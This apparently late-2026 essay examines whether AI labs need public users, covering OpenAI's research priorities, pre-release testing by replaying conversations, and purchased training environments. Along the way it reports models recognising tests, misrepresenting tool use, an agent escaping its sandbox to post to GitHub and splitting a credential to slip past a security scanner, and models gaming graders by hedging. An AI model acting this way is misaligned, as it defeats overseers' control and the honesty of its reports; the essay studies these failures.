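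Agents were the delayed project that mattered most for the frontier, because an agent that can work with tools for hours can run experiments, which a more likeable chatbot can't do. But Anthropic was making progress with coding before the memo, so a delay that began in December can explain only part of OpenAI's later disadvantage.

### Did ChatGPT draw effort away from research?

The stronger evidence of a conflict is how OpenAI allocated computing power over a longer period. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report based on interviews with ten current and former employees, describes a shift from experimental work towards the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits, and those not working on these models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas.

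One of those who left was Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models. He wanted to study continuous learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more computing power and staff. If their account is right, OpenAI may have put the needs of a product with 800 million users ahead of research that could have made those users' data more valuable.

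Commercial pressure was only one reason. Tworek and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also had a technical disagreement that could have arisen at a lab with no customers. Pachocki thought the existing design of language models was more promising than Tworek's approach.

Chen rejected the report's description. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be true. If 60% of computing power went to long-term research, and nine-tenths of that went to language models, researchers with other ideas would share 6% of the total and could easily feel neglected.

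Work on language models is also hard to classify as either product or research. The model that plans someone's holiday in ChatGPT may also write software and prove theorems, so an improvement made for ChatGPT can advance frontier AI. Product work conflicts more clearly with research when it concerns tone, daily visits or video clips. The conflict is also clearer over computing power, since a lab can't use the same chips to serve customers and run an experiment at the same time.

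In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said that chat as a product is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models", because someone who uses it like a search engine may get little direct benefit from a smarter one. When the interviewer asked whether ChatGPT's success had distracted the company, Brockman saw "some truth" in the view that OpenAI had been late to agents. He also called its billion users an investment that would prove worthwhile as people moved from chatting with AI to delegating work to it.

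Brockman had an incentive to defend ChatGPT, so his partial concession is more convincing than his forecast. Altman made a broader admission to TIME, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), that OpenAI had made mistakes in product direction and had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining. Having a popular chatbot could well have contributed to the product mistakes, but the pretraining lag could have had purely technical causes.

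### Why OpenAI turned to coding

Business customers wanted different things from a model than ChatGPT's wider audience did. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 after Anthropic gained ground with programmers and companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Calcalist reports that OpenAI tried to catch up with Claude Code through a revamped Codex and GPT-5.4, which it had optimised for enterprise use. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that OpenAI also dropped projects it regarded as "side quests", including Sora, and put more into coding tools it could sell to businesses.

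Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had to concentrate on projects that supported each other. He said Sora was impressive, but the company couldn't give entertainment the same priority as other work.

Businesses wanted products that were also useful to the labs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. A lab that improves a coding agent for its customers can therefore also use it to develop its next model, whereas a better video generator would help much less.

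More code doesn't speed up research proportionally, though. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### Would researchers have chosen coding anyway?

Labs had good reasons to work on coding even without customer demand. Coding offers verifiable rewards, so it is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. Researchers also write a lot of code, so they notice when a model is bad at it and benefit when it improves. OpenAI released its first Codex model in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was paying for AI-written software.

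Mathematics supports this view. Proofs are also checkable, and few customers pay for them, yet OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the Navier–Stokes problem. Labs evidently work on some checkable skills without waiting for customer demand.

These reasons explain why OpenAI was interested in coding, but not the timing of its shift toward it. It had the same reasons in December 2025, when it prioritized ChatGPT over agents. A few months later, after a rival had won over programmers and companies, it cut other projects to compete for them. Demand probably made the shift faster and larger, even if OpenAI's researchers would have turned to coding eventually.

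Customers also influence which kinds of coding a model learns. The Claude Code tasks that decline most at weekends, and so are presumably done for work, include backend architecture (the structure of the parts of an application that users don't see), fixing connections between programs, and data storage. An AI lab needs some of this for its own systems but has much less use for a model that understands an insurance company's billing software. Without customers, it could concentrate on the code its researchers write and take its training problems from their work.

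A lab without customers could also have noticed that programmers were adopting Claude Code in large numbers, since Anthropic's success was public. But it would not have lost any sales, so it might have been slower to give up a favourite project. On the other hand, it would have had no chatbot to rescue in December 2025 and no commercial reason to delay its work on agents.

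## Does public release reveal failures that internal testing misses?

Public release reveals failures that a lab's own tests miss. But in the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the lab could probably have found the failure without public users. The fixes mostly made the models more honest or better behaved rather than more capable.

### How a rare failure gets past the tests

Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in n tests is:

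1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a lab that runs 10,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it before release. The lab would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After release, 100 million public conversations would contain about 1,000 cases.

A single case may not be enough to reveal a failure, because somebody has to recognise it as a problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used software to search about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the software would reliably detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, so they could rule out only failures more common than about one in 35,000. User feedback can also miss rare failures. If 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, the 1,000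 cases would produce perhaps 10 to 30 ratings among a huge number of other ratings, and fewer if people don't notice the mistake.

A frontier lab can afford 300,000 automated tests, but they cover only situations someone thought of. A failure might affect one in 1,000 conversations with people who mix two languages in a message, and nobody else. If those people account for 1% of conversations, the overall rate is again one in 100,000. A million tests in a single language would miss the failure, while 3,000 conversations with people who mix languages would give a 95% chance of finding it. Public release brings in the people who trigger such failures, even when the lab doesn't know who they are.

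Models can also recognise tests, and may behave differently in them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, and mislabelled only 5% of real conversations as tests. The tests often had a recognisable format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

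Apollo Research, an outside testing group, did not think its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 provided much evidence, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. This account comes from a passage in the model's system card (the safety document published with a model), as quoted by the forum user Igor Ivanov.

### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a model, studies how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. The company once expected AI to become world-changing in a sudden jump, and it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It later came to expect a series of increasingly useful systems. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's argument that, in that case, the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". OpenAI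 also wanted to give society time to adapt and to let people benefit from AI, and a lab can't achieve either by giving a model only to its staff.

OpenAI's recent statements describe a process that starts inside the company. In November 2026, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Both documents are compatible with the original policy, but OpenAI now expects to learn many of its lessons before public release.

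### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can get some of the benefits of a release in advance by replaying real conversations. OpenAI described an early version of this method, called production evaluations, in December 2025. For a fuller study, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed training on their chats, after software had removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, the API, Codex and chats with attached files, so their results mostly apply to consumer chat.

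The method works as follows:

1. Software keeps a conversation up to one of the user's messages and deletes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. AI graders search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. After the release, the researchers make the same counts in real conversations with the new model and compare them with the forecast.

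Replays look much more like real use than ordinary tests do. On three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised or thought about being tested, the rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table shows the rates for six of these kinds, in cases per 100,000 answers.

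| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicted | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking (using the browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched the web) | 11 | 2 | 35 |

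The method was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. Across three releases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's tests based on previously troublesome prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming each rate would stay the same as in GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the replays, because many rates barely changed.

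The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to replay software that did not match the live product closely enough. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without that mismatch, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

Replaying old conversations would still miss some failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only when a model can do something new.

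### Replays for a lab without users

A lab with no users can replay other people's conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The private ChatGPT data gave more accurate forecasts, but the older public chats were a surprisingly good substitute.

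Predictions from public chat data were much less accurate for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and few involved long tasks with tools.

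Artificial conversations may be enough for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 look for misbehaviour in how 15 models from four labs answered WildChat requests. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods agreed on which model behaved better in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly measure a model's general quality, in which case the agreement reveals little about rare and dangerous failures.

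A lab can test an unreleased agent by replaying its own employees' work, but it can't safely let the agent repeat that work on live systems, because the agent might delete files or leak secrets. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

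They tested this on sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. An AI judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the second model had none of these aids. The judge might have missed differences that matter, but the result suggests that staff sessions can fill much of the gap left by WildChat.

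### What kinds of failure did use reveal?

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. It is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 series. When they replayed earlier conversations through GPT-5.1, their software found the problem, so OpenAI could have caught it before the release. A lab without users could probably have caught it too, because calculator hacking was about as common in replays of WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, as in real use.

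Fixing calculator hacking would make a model more honest about its methods but no better at mathematics. The problem also continued after it was discovered, and was three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2.

Anthropic's customers complained about a different kind of failure in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public model, Fable 5, whose safeguards pass requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. Anthropic warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Three months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the next version as a response to feedback on safeguards, price and data retention.

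Anthropic's tests had evidently found the problem, though customers could show which mistakes interfered with their work. Loosening the safeguards makes the product more useful without making the model more capable. Anthropic was already offering selected organisations the same model with fewer restrictions, as Mythos 5. A lab that kept its model in-house would have less need for safeguards against misuse by strangers, so it would lose little by not learning how to adjust them.

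The sycophantic GPT-4o update is similar in that a suitable test could have caught it and the fix changed the model's manner more than its ability. Some fixes don't change the model. Anthropic reported safety issues in Mythos 5 that it had largely addressed by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, leaving a fix in training for later models.

The clearest example of a fix that may have increased capability came from staff use of OpenAI's model for long-running tasks, which kept trying to get around its sandbox. In one test that OpenAI describes, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only on Slack. The public benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them to GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential,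 so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

OpenAI paused access, turned such incidents into new tests and added a monitor that examines the whole task. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the model to remember them made it follow the rules for longer. Remembering instructions is useful in almost any long project, so this training probably improved capability as well as safety.

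### Staff and selected partners

A lab's employees can produce a lot of evidence of failures. If 5,000 employees each start 20 sessions a day, they will produce two million sessions in 20 working days, and a failure that affects one session in 100,000 will occur about 20 times. The lab can also ask employees what went wrong, which is much harder with anonymous users. Employees' work also resembles that of the programmers who buy coding agents.

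Anthropic's staff use its models before release, and one of its system cards includes reports from pilot use and internal monitoring. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that before release, the model helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It says the model also designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics. This work was at least as hard as anything most members of the public would have given it.

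Specialists can find weaknesses that programmers would miss. Anthropic had participants use Mythos 5.2 in two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, and reported the views of 16 participants for each. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's finding that the model made subtle but widespread errors of judgment. For example, it cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. A few dozen people were enough to expose these limits on its scientific ability.

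A restricted release extends testing to other organisations' systems. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of infrastructure providers and cybersecurity companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. They could try abilities that Anthropic blocks for the public, so a lab may learn more about dangerous skills from selected partners than from a general release.

Staff and partners are still a narrow sample. AI researchers know how models fail and can often work around a bad answer without noticing. Few of them will use a chatbot to fill in a benefits form in their second language, or try to defraud someone with it. They may sense that a model's behaviour is slightly off, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, but they can't see how months of flattery affect a lonely teenager. A lab can invite such people to test a model, but only if it already suspects that their experience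 is relevant.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment as more likely in internal use than in external use, presumably partly because employees' AI agents work close to the company's own code and training systems.

A lab that kept its model private could go without fixing many of the failures that only public use reveals, because those failures would not affect its researchers. If it later decided to release a model, it would face them all at once, in a much more powerful model.

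## Can paid experts and purchased training environments replace users?

Labs can buy much of the training data that users rarely supply, especially for skilled work where a professional can say what a good result looks like. The largest developers already buy it, even though they have hundreds of millions of users. Training on purchased tasks also improves models' scores on other tests. But most of the evidence comes from companies that sell such tasks, and those companies have not directly compared the tasks with user data.

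### What labs are buying

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting company and now pays lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write training tasks and grade models' answers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of this came from developers of general-purpose models. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

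Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or roughly $410 million for those six months. At an average of $100 an hour, that would buy about four million hours of work, the equivalent of 4,000 people working full-time over the same period. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced that investors had valued the company at $20 billion and that its network included more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

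Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake compete with Mercor. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that several of these companies used to sell mainly human-labelled data but now sell RL environments too. Investors valued another supplier, Snorkel AI, at $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). A Chinese competitor was valued at $1 billion with only $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, so some of these valuations depend heavily on future growth.

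The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic may have spent more or less than that. Even $1 billion a year would be small compared with Anthropic's computing costs, which reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### How an environment is made

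Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* divides the work of building a training environment into three steps. Builders first create a simulated workplace full of realistic data, then the tools an agent needs to act in it, and finally the tasks and graders.

Surge AI built one such workplace, CoreCraft, a fictional seller of computer parts. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, warranties and other details, along with 23 tools for searching or changing them. The data includes conflicting dates and missing entries, as a real company's would. One search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. GPT-5.2 once used it to look up all of a product's November orders, received exactly ten, and treated the list as complete.

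An invented spreadsheet task shows how the remaining steps work. The simulated company sells garden furniture, and its files include a workbook of orders, a list of returns, regional sales targets and the finance director's emails. An accountant writes the task: "Prepare third-quarter revenue by region for tomorrow's board meeting." One of the emails tells staff to leave out returned orders and gives the exchange rate for Swiss sales. The accountant then writes a rubric with five criteria, each worth one point. Here are the results of four attempts by a model:

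| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives total revenue as €4.21 million | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the correct figure for every region | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the exchange rate in the email | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the two regions below target, and no others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves working formulas in the table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of points | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Attempt B forgot the returns, C also used the wrong exchange rate, and D opened the wrong workbook. In a simple version of the training method, each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average for the group:

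advantage = score − average score

The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.5. Training makes the actions in A much more likely and those in D much less likely. It also makes those in B slightly more likely and those in C slightly less likely, although both got the total wrong. A user who received B might have noticed only that the total looked too high, or noticed nothing.

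If all four attempts had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Builders therefore adjust how hard the tasks are. Several people told Barber and Denain that a model should succeed at least 2–3% of the time at first. If the model never succeeds, a second expert checks that the task is possible by trying it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

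Another model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion, so that model needs testing too. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how Surge AI does this. The person who writes a criterion grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the model gives the same verdict. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, for example by replacing €4.21 million with €4.48 million, and check that the model's verdict changes too. When one criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, the model flagged the words "his heart", and the writer had to define alliteration more precisely.

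Finally, the builders look for ways an agent could cheat. It might find the accountant's solution in a forgotten folder, or copy a bug fix from a later version of the software. Once the builders have removed these shortcuts, the lab can run the task as often as it likes, restoring the original files before each attempt.

### When is an expert's task worth the price?

Most of these tasks cost $200–2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and an elaborate copy of a product such as Slack about $300,000, though one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Much of the money pays for professional time. Epoch AI reports that the tasks in APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of office work, would take a professional 1.8 hours on average. Experts also have to write each task and its rubric and check each other's work.

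Once a product exists, chats cost almost nothing to collect, but the lab has to find the useful ones. Anthropic's Clio sorted conversations for about a twentieth of a cent each. Suppose a lab can search for useful reactions at the same price.

Suppose also that a purchased task costs $1,000 and the lab makes 64 attempts at it in each of five training runs. The lab then gets 320 verdicts at about $3.13 each, excluding the cost of compute. A useful chat gives it one verdict, on an answer that an older model wrote.

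The verdicts also differ in reliability. If success and failure are equally likely beforehand, a yes-or-no verdict that is right with probability p carries this much information, measured in bits:

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A verdict that is always right provides one bit of information, and one decided by a coin toss provides none. A grader that is right 95% of the time provides 0.71 bits, while a user reaction that is right 70% of the time provides 0.12. The table combines these invented accuracy rates with the costs above.

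| Source | Chats with a usable verdict | Cost per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Users, everyday writing | 1 in 100 | $0.41 |
| Users, common office work | 1 in 1,000 | $4.11 |
| Users, specialist work | 1 in 100,000 | $411 |
| Purchased task | Not applicable | $4.38 |

On these assumptions, chats are better value if more than about one in 1,100 contains a usable judgment of the kind of work the lab cares about. That rate is plausible for emails and simple spreadsheets, but much less so for merger contracts, especially since developers usually exclude business accounts from training.

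The calculation leaves out two things that could change the answer. A model learns less from 320 attempts at one task than from 320 different tasks, which favours users. But users often make the same mistakes, such as thanking a model for a wrong answer they can't check, and collecting more of those reactions doesn't help.

Computing costs strengthen the case for good tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that an attempt at a difficult task would soon produce 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, and repeating them in five training runs would cost $2,400. A lab that bought a poor task for $100 to save money could waste far more on computing than it saved. Free chats can also be expensive if training on them uses a lot of computing power and teaches the model little.

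Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They work at Mechanize, which builds environments, so they had an interest in high prices, and they based computing costs on a public price that includes the seller's profit. Barber and Denain found mostly lower prices. According to a later conversation published by Mechanize, labs might want cheaper tasks because models need far more examples than human researchers do. Labs therefore buy large numbers of cheap training tasks and spend more per task on the tests that researchers use to judge progress.

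A lab with users can also combine the two sources by taking a difficult request from a chat and paying an expert to write a rubric for grading answers to it. The resulting task reflects what people need and can be graded reliably. Barber and Denain name Cursor as a company that can build training tasks from its user data in this way.

### Do the gains carry over to other work?

Training a model to run a fictional computer shop might make it better at that and nothing else. To test for this, Surge AI and Mercor trained open models on their own tasks, then tested them on tasks from other companies and researchers. The first three rows below come from Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, the next three from Robinson (2026), *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, and the last from the study by Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, who trained a small model to follow complicated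 instructions.

| Model and training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6, 1,000 CoreCraft tasks | New CoreCraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| | τ²-Bench, customer service in retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| | Toolathlon, long tasks in many applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| GLM-4.7, about 2,000 Mercor tasks | GDPval, work from 44 occupations | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| | Toolathlon | 26.5% | 34.6% |
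| | APEX, professional reasoning without tools | 52.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, about 900 instruction tasks | MultiChallenge, long conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |

The Toolathlon results are encouraging because that test includes managing servers and marking coursework, which have little in common with selling computer parts. GLM 4.6 was also more consistent after the CoreCraft training, solving 17.6% of Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%.

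Mercor's tasks covered law, consulting and corporate finance, but the trained model also improved at medicine. Robinson attributes this to better working habits. For instance, when the model planned medical tests, it kept details that the original model had dropped, such as the need for biopsies during a colonoscopy. Its finance score fell slightly despite the finance training, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Scores on difficult academic questions hardly changed.

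Vendors ran these experiments on their own products, and some of the results come from a single run. Mercor (2026) also reports that its model's final answers on APEX-Agents were about three times as long as the original model's, partly because the original often answered only that it couldn't find the right files. If Mercor's model also gave longer answers on GDPval, their length may have impressed the judges, as it did Arena's voters.

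Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues credit their results to realistic, carefully made tasks, but they haven't compared CoreCraft with simpler versions of it. A cheaper environment, perhaps one written by a model, might have worked nearly as well.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training strongly improved performance on new tasks in the same environment but helped less reliably in unfamiliar ones. Training in several environments made the gains much broader. A lab that relied on purchases would therefore need a varied collection of environments. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* suggests that such a collection is already on sale. Mercor licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields. At $1,000 each, the whole catalogue would cost $50 million, about 0.5% of Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter.

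It is less clear how much these tasks would help a frontier model, because the trained models were behind the frontier and may have learned skills that the best models already had. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI have both users and purchased training data, so having both has not yet been enough to meet that standard.

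### Broken tools and graders that reward hedging

Purchased environments can have faults that a lab doesn't notice until it reads the model's attempts. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a PowerPoint tool that returned nothing even when it had worked, a PDF reader that scrambled tables with several columns, and missing software that agents needed. Fixing these and similar problems raised a model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. One pass through the training tasks in the faulty version would have added about as much.

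If Mercor had trained the model before making the repairs, the model might have learned to work around defects that don't exist in real offices. After the repairs, training on 1,928 tasks raised a larger model's success rate from 16.1% to 27.3%. Most of the gain remained when Mercor replaced the tools with a very different set, so the model had learned more than how to operate Mercor's software.

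In July 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen et al., 2026) reported a more serious fault: models were scoring higher by giving several answers to tasks that had only one. In the furniture example, a model could write that revenue was "€4.21 million, or €4.48 million including returns". A grader that checks only for the correct figure would award the point, but the finance director would still have to work out which figure to show the board.

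Mercor responded by having experts review the tasks three times and by introducing a new grader that gives hedged answers no credit. Some older models' scores fell by more than 20% under the new grader, even though their instructions warned them about the penalty. The new grader also rejected correct answers more often, with an error rate of 8.0% instead of 5.3%. Bennett and colleagues were fixing a test, but a lab that used the old grader as a training reward could have taught its model to hedge.

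A purchased environment has no real users to complain about this kind of cheating, so the lab has to pay someone to look for it. Barber and Denain's interviewees called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment. Several also thought that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them.

### Do the vendors depend on users themselves?

Even if experts can write good tasks, someone has to decide which tasks are worth writing. One researcher told Barber and Denain that task creators need to know "how people are actually using these tools". Another suggested a heavy user of Claude Code might understand a model's limits better than an AI researcher. Foody writes that "the clearest picture of that work lives inside enterprises", and says what Mercor learns from businesses improves its work for labs.

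Much of this knowledge is available without a public product. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares AI tests with an official list of 18,797 tasks that American workers do, and finds that the tests cover only 924 of them. A lab could choose a neglected occupation from the list and hire people who do that work to try its model, and they would soon find out where it fails.

The list would be less helpful for new kinds of work that people invent once they have a capable model. A lab without users would depend on vendors to learn about such work from businesses that use other companies' models, probably with some delay.

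Buying from vendors makes it easier for a lab to keep its model secret than using Arena does, because vendors can deliver an environment as software that runs on the lab's own computers, so outsiders never have to use the model. The orders can still reveal which skills the lab is working on, and Barber and Denain say this is one reason labs build more environments themselves. Exclusive rights to an environment also cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights.

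A lab that relied entirely on purchases would need several suppliers, because any one of them can fail. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, when Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor was buying a company that builds environments.

### Why labs with users still buy data

OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, according to SemiAnalysis, even though it could have studied how hundreds of millions of people use the web with ChatGPT. At the reported price of $20,000 each, 300 copies would have cost $6 million. OpenAI evidently thought it needed something that its users' conversations didn't provide, most likely a place where an agent could make thousands of mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, without affecting real users.

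Labs spend a lot on these purchases, which is good evidence that user data alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence that users are unnecessary, because a lab may need users to show what a model should learn and experts to help teach it. Labs also collect chats, but this is little evidence that they need them, since chats cost them almost nothing.

Newer labs can buy expert data from the same suppliers without first building a popular chatbot. Mercor's customers include Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which have far fewer users than OpenAI.

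### Buying records of real work

Labs can also buy records of work that people have already done. OOAK, a startup in Paris, pays companies with 50 to 500 employees for access to their emails, chats, documents, code and project files, and turns them into training environments. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) reports that most deals cost $50,000 to $1 million and that about 70 companies have signed up. At that size, the companies would have between 3,500 and 35,000 employees in total. OOAK says the demand comes from frontier labs in the United States.

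These records can show how a decision turned out, which chats seldom do. For example, OOAK can link an inventory order to the records of whether the goods reached the warehouse. If a $300,000 deal yielded 300 usable tasks, the records would cost $1,000 per task. That is within the range that labs already pay for tasks by experts, though OOAK would still have to build the environments.

However, the recorded decision isn't always the right one. If a manager chose an expensive supplier and the goods arrived on time, a grader based on the records might reward the model for doing the same. If the model chose a cheaper supplier, the records couldn't show whether that supplier would have delivered, and a simulated supplier might not behave like a real one.

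Emails and finished files also leave out much of how people work. A screen recording could show an accountant opening a list of returns, noticing a duplicate and correcting the formula, while the company's files might contain only the final table. A lab could record its own staff or pay people in other professions to record their work, so it wouldn't need a public product for this either. But the recordings would also capture messages from colleagues and customers who had not agreed to take part.

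OOAK faces the same problem with company records. Its software replaces each person's name with a consistent substitute, staff remove other identifying details, and the supplier approves a sample before a lab receives anything. These steps may not satisfy the GDPR, which also protects the people who wrote the emails.

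## Can models generate their own training signal?

In mathematics and programming, a lab can get much of its training signal from models and automatic checkers. A model writes a problem, another copy attempts it, and a program checks the result. This method works less well as answers become harder to check, and it probably works worst where success depends on how a person reacts.

### Rewards that a program can compute

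The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration in January 2025. It took a model that had only been pretrained, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it mainly for getting them right, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began training its main release, R1, on thousands of readable examples.

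DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares several attempts at the same problem, as in the garden-furniture example, but also divides by how much the scores vary:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and each scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If two are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. The model learns nothing from problems it always solves, so the lab needs a steady supply of harder ones as the model improves.

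### Models that set their own problems

Self-play can provide a training signal. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level entirely from games against itself, which was possible because the rules determine who wins. In self-play with language models, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them.

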